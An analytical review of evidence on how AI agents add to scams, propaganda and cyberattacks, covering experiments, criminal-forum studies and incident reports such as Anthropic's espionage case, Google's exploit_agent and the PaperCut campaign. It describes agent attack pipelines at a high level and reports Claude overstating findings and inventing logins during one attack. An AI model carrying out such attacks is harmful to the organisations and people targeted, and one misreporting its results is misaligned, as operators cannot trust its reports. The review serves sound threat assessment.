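*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent with human operators. For a week, each participant texted with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent that remembered earlier conversations and could decide to restart one that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

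Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did what the agent asked and about four (18%) did what the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the agent more than the human and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called the agent's company "almost addictive".

The human partners were new to this work, and scammers with months of practice might have done better. The human and the agent also recommended different apps, ten other participants dropped out, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial is good evidence that an agent can hold a friendly conversation for a week and build trust, but weaker evidence that agents would take more money than experienced criminals do.

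The baseline is human labour, which can be very cheap because many of the workers are trafficking victims held in guarded compounds. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% found victims and built trust with them by text message, work that an agent could in principle take over. But insiders interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said forced labour still cost less than access to models. They also said only senior staff handled the last stage, getting the money.

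Model prices have fallen a lot since then, which weakens the first obstacle. Comparing wages with model fees also leaves out the cost of housing and guarding the workers and the risk of police raids. Lower prices matter less for the second obstacle, since the bosses didn't want a mistake at the end to waste weeks of preparation.

### Voice agents

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) had agents attempt five phone scams five times each. Success rates ranged from 20% to 60% by scam and were 36% overall. A successful call cost between $0.12 and $2.51 in model fees, with an average below $0.75 that excludes failed calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, the total is about $1.80 per success.

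A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so these rates measure how often the agents could carry out the necessary actions, not how often they could persuade anybody. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested persuasion with a system that could only talk. It called 240 people playing the part of a company secretary, and 52% of them gave away sensitive information. The information was invented, which gave them less reason to guard it.

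Neither experiment included a human caller, so they can't show whether the systems did better or worse than ordinary phone scammers. A recorded message can reach just as many phones very cheaply, but it can't answer questions, so the systems could have a large advantage over recordings.

Voice agents were still unreliable in 2026, even at lawful work. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested them on simulated customer service calls, and they completed between 17% and 45% of the calls. The overall success rate fell from 56% when the customer made two requests to 24% when the customer made four. Failures matter less to a scammer than to a company, because a scammer can call somebody else, but long and complicated scams probably still need a person to step in.

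### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on propaganda comes from a real campaign that switched to a language model partway through. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet and belonged to an influence operation with ties to Russia. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023.

Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word from a few other outlets, often replacing the outlet's name with its own. After that date, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. Outsiders know about the model because the operators' instructions sometimes slipped into the published text. Some of these slips show a model scoring articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

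Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues compared it with a busy earlier period because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. They couldn't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time.

Copying and pasting already takes almost no effort, so the model can't have saved much writing. Wack and colleagues suggest that the model instead let the site draw on more sources. The site had depended on a few highly partisan outlets whose articles already had the slant it wanted. With a model, it could take stories from mainstream American media or Russian state media, translate them where necessary and add the slant itself. Its articles also covered a wider range of topics after the switch.

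To measure persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Articles from both periods increased readers' agreement with their claims. The later ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible before and after. The model therefore increased the amount and variety of propaganda without making each article more persuasive. The study didn't measure how many people read the additional articles, so the effect on public opinion is unknown.

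DC Weekly used a model to generate and score text, but no published evidence shows an agent planning the campaign or running accounts. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) describes similar leaked prompts from another campaign that rewrote press articles. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people who make or fight propaganda in India and Taiwan. The interviews suggest that AI helped mainly by making it easier to work across languages and formats and to avoid detection, rather than by making lies more convincing.

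### Fake accounts old and new

A scripted social bot posts messages from a list, reposts chosen accounts or adds likes on a schedule. McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, an interview with two researchers about propaganda, notes that older fake accounts were often recognizable because they misused slang or copied material. When accounts repeat the same text, a platform can also find many of them by searching for one sentence.

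*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes "fox8", a network of Twitter accounts that used a language model to write posts. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They routinely interacted with one another, and they filled the replies, reposts and likes of at least one outside account. A script could have done the reposting and liking. The model supplied fresh wording, which makes the accounts harder to find by matching text. The botnet was otherwise familiar, and the study of what the accounts shared gives no reason to call them agents.

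Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that groups of cooperating agents could imitate how people behave in online communities and adjust their tactics as they go. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which builds on their work, distinguishes such swarms from botnets because the agents keep identities or roles over time, share information, respond to feedback, and pursue a common aim with some independence.

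By that definition, DC Weekly was not a swarm and, on the available evidence, neither was fox8. A swarm would add much more to conventional automation than either did, because a script can't argue with a stranger or notice that a message isn't working. But this is still a forecast. As of October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* found the components emerging but no proof that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves call the eventual impact "not predetermined".

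### Filters, payment checks and reach

A sceptic can object that better writing makes little difference, because spam filters, platform rules and banks stop fraud no matter who wrote the message, and because propagandists have more trouble finding an audience than producing text.

The objection is weakest for spam filters. Many email programs blocked the ordinary spam that Heiding and colleagues started with until they edited it, often because people had already reported the same text or links. Such filters work against templates. The German university exempted the trial emails from its spam filter, but when the researchers separately tested the filter on 3,949 emails, it flagged one. They think emails written individually by people would be just as hard to catch. But people could never write them by the thousand, so filters that rely on repetition blocked mass mail in particular, and models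 remove much of that protection.

Other parts of a campaign are still repetitive. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their emails once it had learned the senders' names. Heiding and colleagues budget one cent per email for new internet domains, because filters block overused ones. These limits apply equally to criminals with and without AI.

Defenders can use models too. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is a small sample, and a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of them. Romance scams are harder to filter because the messages are friendly and mostly harmless until the scammer asks for money. Three widely used content filters detected none of the scam conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested.

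The sceptic has a stronger case about what happens after the click. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. Banks add another check, which works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. In the trial with older volunteers, one of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

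These defences reduce the number of victims that models add, but not to zero. Suppose that 10,000 people receive phishing emails and 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. If 6% of people click on generic emails written without models, about 14 will pay. If 10% click on emails personalised by models, 23 or 24 will pay, so models add about nine victims. If banks then stop half of all fraudulent payments, models add about five. Stronger checks could also deter some criminals entirely. In Heiding and colleagues' analysis, with the lowest payment rate and American wages, even phishing run by AI alone earned $11 an hour less than an ordinary job.

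Warnings also help people resist machines. In the phone experiment with the pretend secretaries, 46 of 60 people gave away information when they had no warning, compared with 20 of 60 after the most explicit warning.

Reach seems to be the main limit on propaganda. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Russian operation around the 2016 American election, in which 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week through 470 pages, accounts and groups. It reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and researchers still disagree about whether it had much effect. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months studied, most of them copied or rewritten. The totals aren't strictly comparable, since a blog comment or a meme is not an article, but they suggest that producing propaganda in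 volume was already cheap. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that distributing propaganda probably costs far more than writing it.

Agents that ran convincing accounts by themselves might lower that cost, but they would still need real followers and accounts that the platform hadn't blocked. The studies of DC Weekly and fox8 don't measure either.

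## What cybercrime forums show about adoption

An agent that works in an experiment may still be useless to criminals, or they may not try it. Some evidence about what they do try comes from cybercrime forums, where people trade tools, stolen data and advice, usually under false names. Hughes and colleagues conducted what they believe is the first community-wide study of how forum users have taken up generative AI. They found plenty of interest up to the end of 2025 but little change in how people commit cybercrime, which supports the sceptical argument.

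### Cybercrime as a small business

Hughes and colleagues treat cybercriminals as people running small technology companies. They build on *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021). *Silicon den* describes six stages in the growth of a new kind of crime, from the conditions that make it possible to the point where it stops growing, and these stages can overlap. The table applies these stages to search-engine spam, in which people mass-produce web pages to attract visitors from Google and earn money from advertisements. The details come from forum discussions that Hughes and colleagues read.

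| Stage | Question | Search-engine spam |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What makes the scheme possible? | Advertisers pay for visitors, and search engines supply them |
| Barriers to entry | What does a newcomer need? | Very little, since ready-made page templates are easy to get |
| Scaling | How does it grow? | Language models fill hundreds of pages with text |
| Bottlenecks | What slows it down? | People still have to edit the pages, or search engines rank them low |
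| Competition and defence | Who pushes back? | Google changes its rankings, and rivals publish similar pages |
| Saturation | What finally limits it? | Income per page falls as spam multiplies and people ask chatbots instead of searching |

A new tool makes a crime grow only if it eases whatever limits that crime. Hughes and colleagues think that coding is seldom the obstacle, because so much criminal software is ready-made, and that organisation and business sense matter more. Criminals also have little money for experiments. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues describe them as running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang can't raise money from investors, so it must fund new products from its profits.

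Hughes and colleagues describe two ways in which AI might change this economy. They call the more dramatic one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, one person runs a largely automated criminal business, using agents for work that now takes a gang and its hired suppliers. The business would still need some human labour, partly because home-made tools are unreliable and partly because police, technology companies and rival criminals would keep disrupting it.

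The milder scenario is "vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. In this scenario, criminals use AI here and there for coding and simple automation. Skilled programmers get somewhat more done, and beginners flood the market with fragile programs they don't understand, but the criminal economy stays much as it was. Vibercrime mostly uses models at build time, whereas the Stand-Alone Complex requires them at run time.

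### Choosing the threads

The posts came from CrimeBB, a research collection of more than 100 million forum posts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Hughes and colleagues searched it for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025. A single matching post brought in its whole thread, and the search words included "model" and "prompt", which have many other uses. The total therefore shows very little about how often criminals discuss AI.

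The researchers then used a topic model, software that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI, and these never contained more than 100 threads a month. That count is probably too low, because when the researchers checked the software on forum sections devoted to AI, it had failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic. The changes over time are more informative than the totals. Talk about chatbots' writing and automated articles came soon after ChatGPT's release, while talk about coding assistants and lost jobs grew later.

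Two researchers closely read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as being about vibe coding or hacking with AI. Four-fifths of the threads they read closely therefore came from a selection that favoured coding, and Hughes and colleagues say this selection alone would have been badly misleading. The random threads contained more common uses of AI that the model had missed altogether. One of the researchers also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

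The model had labelled 106 threads as cases where AI helped someone overcome a barrier. When the researchers read the threads, they found the individual labels almost always wrong and didn't use them, although a reliable count would have been very useful for measuring uplift. The study's conclusions about skill therefore rest on two people's reading and don't include percentages.

### Beginners and ready-made scripts

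Beginners gained little from AI in these threads. More experienced users told them to learn some programming first so they could tell which part of AI-written code was broken and how to ask for a fix. When one user described using a chatbot to disguise malicious code, another mocked the result, saying security analysts would only need to work an hour a day if this was the next generation of malware.

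Beginners also had an alternative in ready-made scripts, which still dominated the market for criminal software. Developers sold these scripts or gave them away once they had become less effective. For somebody who can't test code, a script that other people have already used is safer than a new one from a chatbot. This fairly directly supports the sceptic's second premise, that people who lack the skill can get the result from someone who has it.

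Ready-made tools don't remove every obstacle, though. According to TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don't simply buy their technology off the shelf*, Rolf van Wegberg concluded in 2020 that aspiring cybercriminals still faced many barriers to buying technical capabilities on underground markets. AI could in principle help people those markets don't serve. Hughes and colleagues saw hardly any sign of this before 2026, but they could have missed beginners who had less reason to visit a forum because a chatbot gave them everything they needed.

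Skilled users did better. One wanted a script that would download his emails and send him a list of the subject lines. He had spent an hour trying ten from the internet, and none did this. ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the success stories were like this, and many came from people's lawful jobs or hobbies. Users spent some of the time they saved checking the code. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new security flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

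Such accounts aren't a reliable measure of the gain, because people judge their own productivity badly. Hughes and colleagues cite a trial from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer when they used them.

### Criminal chatbots

Much press coverage of AI and cybercrime has been about chatbots advertised for criminal use, such as WormGPT. Forum users mostly asked for free access to these products or speculated about what they might do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used them to learn to hack or to write working tools. Even in its peak month, WormGPT came up in fewer than 25 threads.

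People who said they had developed one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get similar results from a free model. Other evidence fits this account. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation which found that 212 criminal AI services depended on only eight underlying ones. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 32 relevant listings from a search of three forums for uncensored models (those without the usual restrictions). Twenty promoted finished products, and in the other twelve, people who knew the technology explained how to run such a model on one's own computer.

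Security companies reported much the same. Sophos counted ten of these criminal chatbots in November 2023. About a year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* added only three and described many criminals as still focused on "business as usual". Sophos sells protection against cybercrime, so it had no commercial reason to understate the threat.

Hughes and colleagues also doubt that chatbots will replace forums as teachers. People who take up hacking want company and a reputation as well as instructions, and many forum users resented posts written by chatbots. Several worried that relying on AI would erode their own skills. Some accepted its use only by people who could already program, so a hacker's standing still depended mainly on skill. These attitudes probably slow adoption among people who want to belong to a hacking community. They matter less to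 people who only want money, and Hughes and colleagues report that fraud forums increasingly resemble meetings of small-time marketers, with more talk of sales figures than of hacking.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

AI caught on most in schemes where each attempt earned so little that people had already automated heavily. Search-engine spammers used models to write blog posts and to turn scraped lists, such as directories of local doctors, into sentences. Others generated e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Much of this is closer to nuisance than to serious crime, so widespread use doesn't imply much added harm.

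Even here, people did a lot of the work. They copied text in and out of the chatbot, edited it and added pictures. One spammer only had the model expand his own paragraphs, hoping Google wouldn't notice.

Operators of social media bots had long hidden the signs of automation by varying the timing of posts and mixing in some human activity. They also used models to vary the wording, as in the fox8 botnet. Hughes and colleagues regard this as one of the more important uses they found, but it still required considerable skill in running large numbers of accounts, which is different from programming skill.

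In romance scams and the sale of fake sexual chats, some people used AI to try to talk to more victims at once, while others used it to put more effort into a few, with better pictures and cloned voices. People also used it to get fake accounts past identity checks. One seller described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, appearing on a video call with a false face, which no conventional script could have done. But another user thought automated chats were easy to expose with a complicated question.

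AI also made some of these businesses less profitable. Forum users complained that victims had grown suspicious of automated messages and that some lonely people now talked to chatbots instead. A few recommended advertising a real woman and charging more for her. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants had no reason to suspect that either partner was a machine. If suspicion keeps spreading, agents may do worse in real scams than they did in that experiment.

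Hughes and colleagues were more worried about harassment than about hacking. One seller offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes for $1 each, or 90 for $75. The researchers also concluded that safeguards on mainstream models had discouraged large-scale misuse by making it more work, even though people can get around them.

Threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the decline may be a sign of success, because people stopped asking for advice once their methods worked. If they are right, the number of threads about a technology can fall while its use rises.

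### Agents and cashing out

Herley argues that the need for money mules to cash out stolen funds limits bank fraud. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion, up to the end of 2025, of using agents for cashing out or any other part of running a criminal business. Nobody seemed to be selling AI services for managing servers or botnets either.

A separate study of Dread, a large dark-web forum, supports the same conclusion. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers about 373,000 posts and comments written in nine Dread communities between February 2018 and January 2026. Mentions of 32 AI-related expressions, mostly product names, rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards, but they still made up only 0.30% of all the content.

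The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions of AI. The bank fraud community had three and the money laundering community had five. Both communities are small, but they would have had about 24 mentions between them if AI had come up there as often as it did across all the communities other than hacking. People discussing how to cash out had therefore barely mentioned AI.

Sundriyal and colleagues say that fraudsters are absorbing AI "rapidly but unevenly". They counted how often people named AI products, but someone who mentions ChatGPT may be using it, complaining about it or sharing news about it. Their search would also miss a launderer who wrote only "AI" or "my agent".

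Hughes and colleagues report that when something works, forum users usually start selling it or writing guides to it. The lack of forum discussion about agents is therefore informative, since a useful criminal agent should have produced a market. But Hughes and colleagues also found that when users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already offered. People who can subscribe to an ordinary agent don't need to buy one from a criminal, so the missing market is stronger evidence that specialised criminal agents were rare than that criminals weren't using ordinary ones.

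*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) offers more signs of run-time use. The study analysed 163 conversations among 1,661 people from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, some with strict entry requirements. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, call centres featured prominently. Posts described assistants that listened in on fraudulent calls, suggested replies to the human operator and passed victims on to other staff. A human still speaks to the victim, so the gain is in how well or how fast each operator works.

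Fewer conversations were about malware, and contributors stressed that turning a model's code into a working attack took expertise. Dupont expects fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers. This and the reported scarcity of successful custom-made criminal models agree with what Hughes and colleagues found on open forums. Because Dupont and colleagues selected conversations about AI, the study can't show what share of criminals use it.

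### People the forums miss

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Established gangs and government hackers are the groups with the money and staff to build something new, and they have little reason to discuss their methods there. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that users may have moved to Telegram or Discord, and that the real innovation may be happening in other communities. Their study is therefore much better evidence about small-time offenders than about the people who cause the largest single losses.

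Even among forum users, a small minority writes much of the content. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of it, and most of the others were active for less than a day. Forum discussion can also mislead in either direction, because sellers exaggerate what their products do, while someone with a profitable method may keep quiet so that nobody copies it.

The researchers' own views could also affect the findings, which depend heavily on how they interpreted the threads. Collier had argued before ChatGPT existed that cybercrime involves less technical brilliance than people think. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observed that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, and blamed the incentives of those involved. Someone with that background might be quick to dismiss a boast about AI. But Dupont and colleagues, a separate team using different data, found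 similar doubts about AI among forum users.

Security companies can see things that academics can't, including private channels and attacks on their customers, but they sell protection against the threats they describe. Dupont and colleagues cite a cautionary example from outside the industry, a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management which claimed that 80% of ransomware used AI and which security professionals quickly debunked. Dupont's study reaches cautious conclusions, though it relied on data and search tools from Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums for its clients and employs one of the study's three researchers.

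Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes people selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and buyers who then asked one another for help with basic setup. Hughes and colleagues saw the same trade in accounts. The sales show demand for the models, but not how buyers used them.

### After January 2026

The 97,895 threads end before the models of spring 2026 were released, so they don't cover how criminals responded to the agents with the strongest experimental results. Hughes and colleagues therefore discuss January to mid-2026 separately, without comparable counts. In those months, forum users took up Claude for coding in large numbers, much as the software industry did. Coding this way went from an experiment to normal practice, mostly for the general programming that any online business needs.

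Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI. Their complaints are compatible with RAND's retest, which suggested that a coding agent could help beginners a great deal. RAND set defined challenges without active defenders, whereas a beginner on a forum has to choose a target, keep the program running and find a way to get paid. Some of those who complained may also have been using ordinary chatbots or weaker models.

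Many forum users announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In Anderson and colleagues' terms, AI had lowered a barrier to entry, and the newcomers ran into a later bottleneck. Users also reported falling prices for software work, as one would expect when many more people can do it.

Forum users had also begun to discuss agents. People used them to run bots and to do the "boring" administrative and maintenance work that holds back many criminal businesses, but the posts don't show how many people did this or whether they made money from it.

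Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI might increase cybercrime mainly through the job market. Since mid-2025, forum users have written more and more about losing programming work to AI, and some have been combining low-paid manual jobs with fraud. If layoffs caused by AI push skilled developers into crime, the harm they do will be part of AI's marginal risk even if they commit their crimes without using AI.

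## Incident reports and honeypots

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and security companies investigate break-ins at their customers, so both learn of attacks that nobody mentions on a forum. Since August 2025 they have published a series of cases in which agents carried out much of the attack. To judge what the agents added, a reader needs to know what the model did in each case, what standard tools did, how much a person decided, what harm followed, and whether a script could have done the same work.

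### Anthropic's cases from 2025

The earliest of these cases appears in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), which describes a criminal who used a coding agent to steal organisations' data and extort money from them. According to OODA Loop, the campaign hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare organisations, emergency services and government bodies. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person with agents could now do what might have taken a team, and that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

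Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the campaign more modestly, saying that the attacker got in through compromised VPNs, the private connections staff use to reach a company network from outside, and that humans remained "very much in the loop". Although copying files off a network is easy to script, finding one's way around 17 unfamiliar networks is not. A gang could still have done that by hand, so the agent probably saved labour more than it made anything new possible. The August report also covered a seller of AI-generated ransomware, a case of build-time use in which the customers got an ordinary program.

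The November report mainly describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

Claude Code searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen logins on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used open-source penetration testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own software mainly connected these tools to the model and kept track of progress. People picked the targets and approved the important steps: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen logins, and choosing which data to take.

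Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Even if each hour of the agent's work needed ten minutes of review, one person could in principle supervise six such attacks at once. The testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues stepped in about once every eight and a half minutes, so the spies seem to have delegated much more.

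They also had to check the agent's work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Critics objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. The report left out the internet addresses, digital fingerprints of malicious files and other traces of an attacker that security companies usually publish so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the pace and pattern of activity, which reached several operations per second. A person could not type each command at that pace, but an ordinary scanner is just as fast, so speed alone can't show how many of the important decisions the model made.

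The objection is a good reason to treat the percentage as a rough guess, but not to dismiss the case. Other companies have since described similar operations, some with much better evidence. If Anthropic's account is right, a script could have run each tool but not decided which of hundreds of results to follow up. Skilled people normally do that, and a well-resourced state group can hire them, so the agent mostly saved staff time. Nobody knows whether the group would have got into more or fewer than a handful of the 30 targets by hand.

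### Google's reports from February to September 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes a regular report on attackers' use of AI, based on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigates. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains to using malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running.

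The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was less alarming. AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware, but Google had not seen government-backed hackers or propagandists gain any "breakthrough capabilities". One new piece of malware, HONESTCUE, used Gemini to write part of its code each time it ran, probably to make it harder to detect. This was a narrow use of AI at run time, and Google suspected that one person or a small group was still trying out the idea.

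Google also reported growing interest in agents among attackers but no evidence that anyone was using them in real attacks. Anthropic had described such an attack three months earlier. The most likely explanation for the difference is that each company mainly sees its own models and customers. If one company hasn't seen a kind of attack, that is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

In May, Google's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals had a script that bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing servers, and they planned to use it on many victims at once. Google warned the maker, which may have prevented the attack. The criminals would still have needed valid passwords.

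Google based its belief on the script's style, which included textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an official-looking severity score that the model had apparently invented. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and had a model write the code.

Conventional tools would probably have missed this flaw. Fuzzers look for crashes, and other scanners look for known kinds of coding mistakes, but this program ran exactly as written. Its developer had built in an exception that contradicted the login rule, and noticing the contradiction requires understanding the rule's purpose. A skilled person reading the code could have found it, so the fair comparison is with the cost of that person's time. The finished exploit was conventional automation.

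The May report also described PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that sends a description of the screen to Gemini and carries out the taps and swipes the model sends back. Fixed rules handle the differences between phones' menus badly, so calling a model at run time adds to what conventional programming can do. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store and did not report how many people the malware had affected.

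By May, Google had also seen a suspected Chinese group use two publicly available agent systems against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. Attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. Google had seen no breakthrough in propaganda.

September's edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", made a stronger claim. Its leading example was a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud computers and used them to run a large password-stealing campaign. ITPro reports that the attacker planned, built and launched it in under six hours with a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. Programs that collect passwords in bulk already existed, so the AI mostly made the building faster. Measuring how much faster would require knowing how long a competent programmer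 takes to do the same job. CyberInsider reports that agents of this kind can also troubleshoot their own failures.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, reports that agents carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. One case combined conventional software with agents. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that developers had left in the code. The search used an existing scanner and needed no judgement from a model. Another affiliate then used agents for the less predictable task of working through a software company's systems to reach the data of about 200 of its customers.

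Anthropic also described Russian spies whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected their malware and rebuilt it when they did. Defenders have long forced attackers to spend time and money on new tools by learning to recognise the old ones. If an agent can replace a tool in hours, attackers need to spend much less, although Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory".

### exploit_agent

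On 16 November 2026, Google described a system it had found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watched widely used web software for security updates. When one came out, agents compared the old and new code, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Nobody had to approve or direct each step. Comments in the code were in Russian, and stolen data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

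In an earlier attack, in May, an attacker used AI to find a flaw and write an exploit. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the later attack was the first her team had identified in which models also carried out the break-in. A person still had to install the system and give it access to models, and the concentration of French victims suggests that someone chose where to direct it.

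Conventional programs could already do much of what exploit_agent did. For decades, programs have been able to list the differences between two versions of a file, and a script can try a supplied exploit on every server on the internet. Only the step in between, writing the exploit, used to take a skilled person. Mythos Preview wrote exploits from some Firefox patches in Anthropic's tests, so agents can plausibly do the same for ordinary web software.

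John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, says in Matthews (2026), *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, that attackers mostly aren't using groundbreaking methods and are "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". That fits the first premise of the sceptical argument, since people could already exploit known flaws, but it counts against the third, that agents do it no better or more widely. Speed matters a lot for known flaws because most vulnerable computers are still unprotected in the first days after an update appears.

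According to Matthews, the tools also often left traces that security teams could recognise, and some of the exploits didn't work. Otto reports that after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI.

The stolen data shows that exploit_agent had victims, but Google did not say how many organisations it had breached, and the number could be anywhere from a few to hundreds. The case with the least human involvement is therefore one of the least informative about harm.

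### Two campaigns with numbers

There are better figures for two other campaigns from the autumn of 2026. One targeted PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage their printers. Its makers announced a security problem on 27 August, and four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began building an exploit. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, reconstructed what followed almost minute by minute. The attacker used hundreds of agents running OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

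The attacker started with an empty folder and made the first break-in just under four hours later. The full campaign began the next day and got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end, it had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education.

The agents may have contributed least to the fastest part of the attack. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reports that the AI-assisted work produced a multithreaded tool, which attacks many targets at the same time, with built-in rules for sorting failures and trying again. This is conventional automation that a model helped to write, and the Mirai botnet spread even faster without any AI. The agents presumably saved the most time in the four hours before, when they turned a published fix into a working attack, a job that used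 to take skilled people weeks.

The models remained in use after the tool was ready. GreyNoise records that when a bug appeared in the middle of the campaign, the system found and fixed it automatically, which a script could not have done. But the agents were less reliable than a script at avoiding excluded countries. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, yet the victims included servers in Brazil, South Africa and China, and GreyNoise doesn't know why. A simple filter with correct location data would normally have excluded those servers.

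Agents had removed the bottleneck of breaking in, and the attacker then had access to more networks than it used. GreyNoise saw it take full control of the network at 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified. Where the attacker did pursue full control, it took between five minutes and two and a half hours, so GreyNoise attributes delays of several days to the attacker's own inaction. An ordinary web firewall blocked at least one attempt. It isn't clear what the attacker wanted the access for, or whether any victim lost money.

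The other campaign ran on Cairn, an open-source system for coordinating agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen criminals' copies that had accidentally been left open to view. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the most active of these criminals, a Chinese speaker. Starting on 25 September, this hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours.

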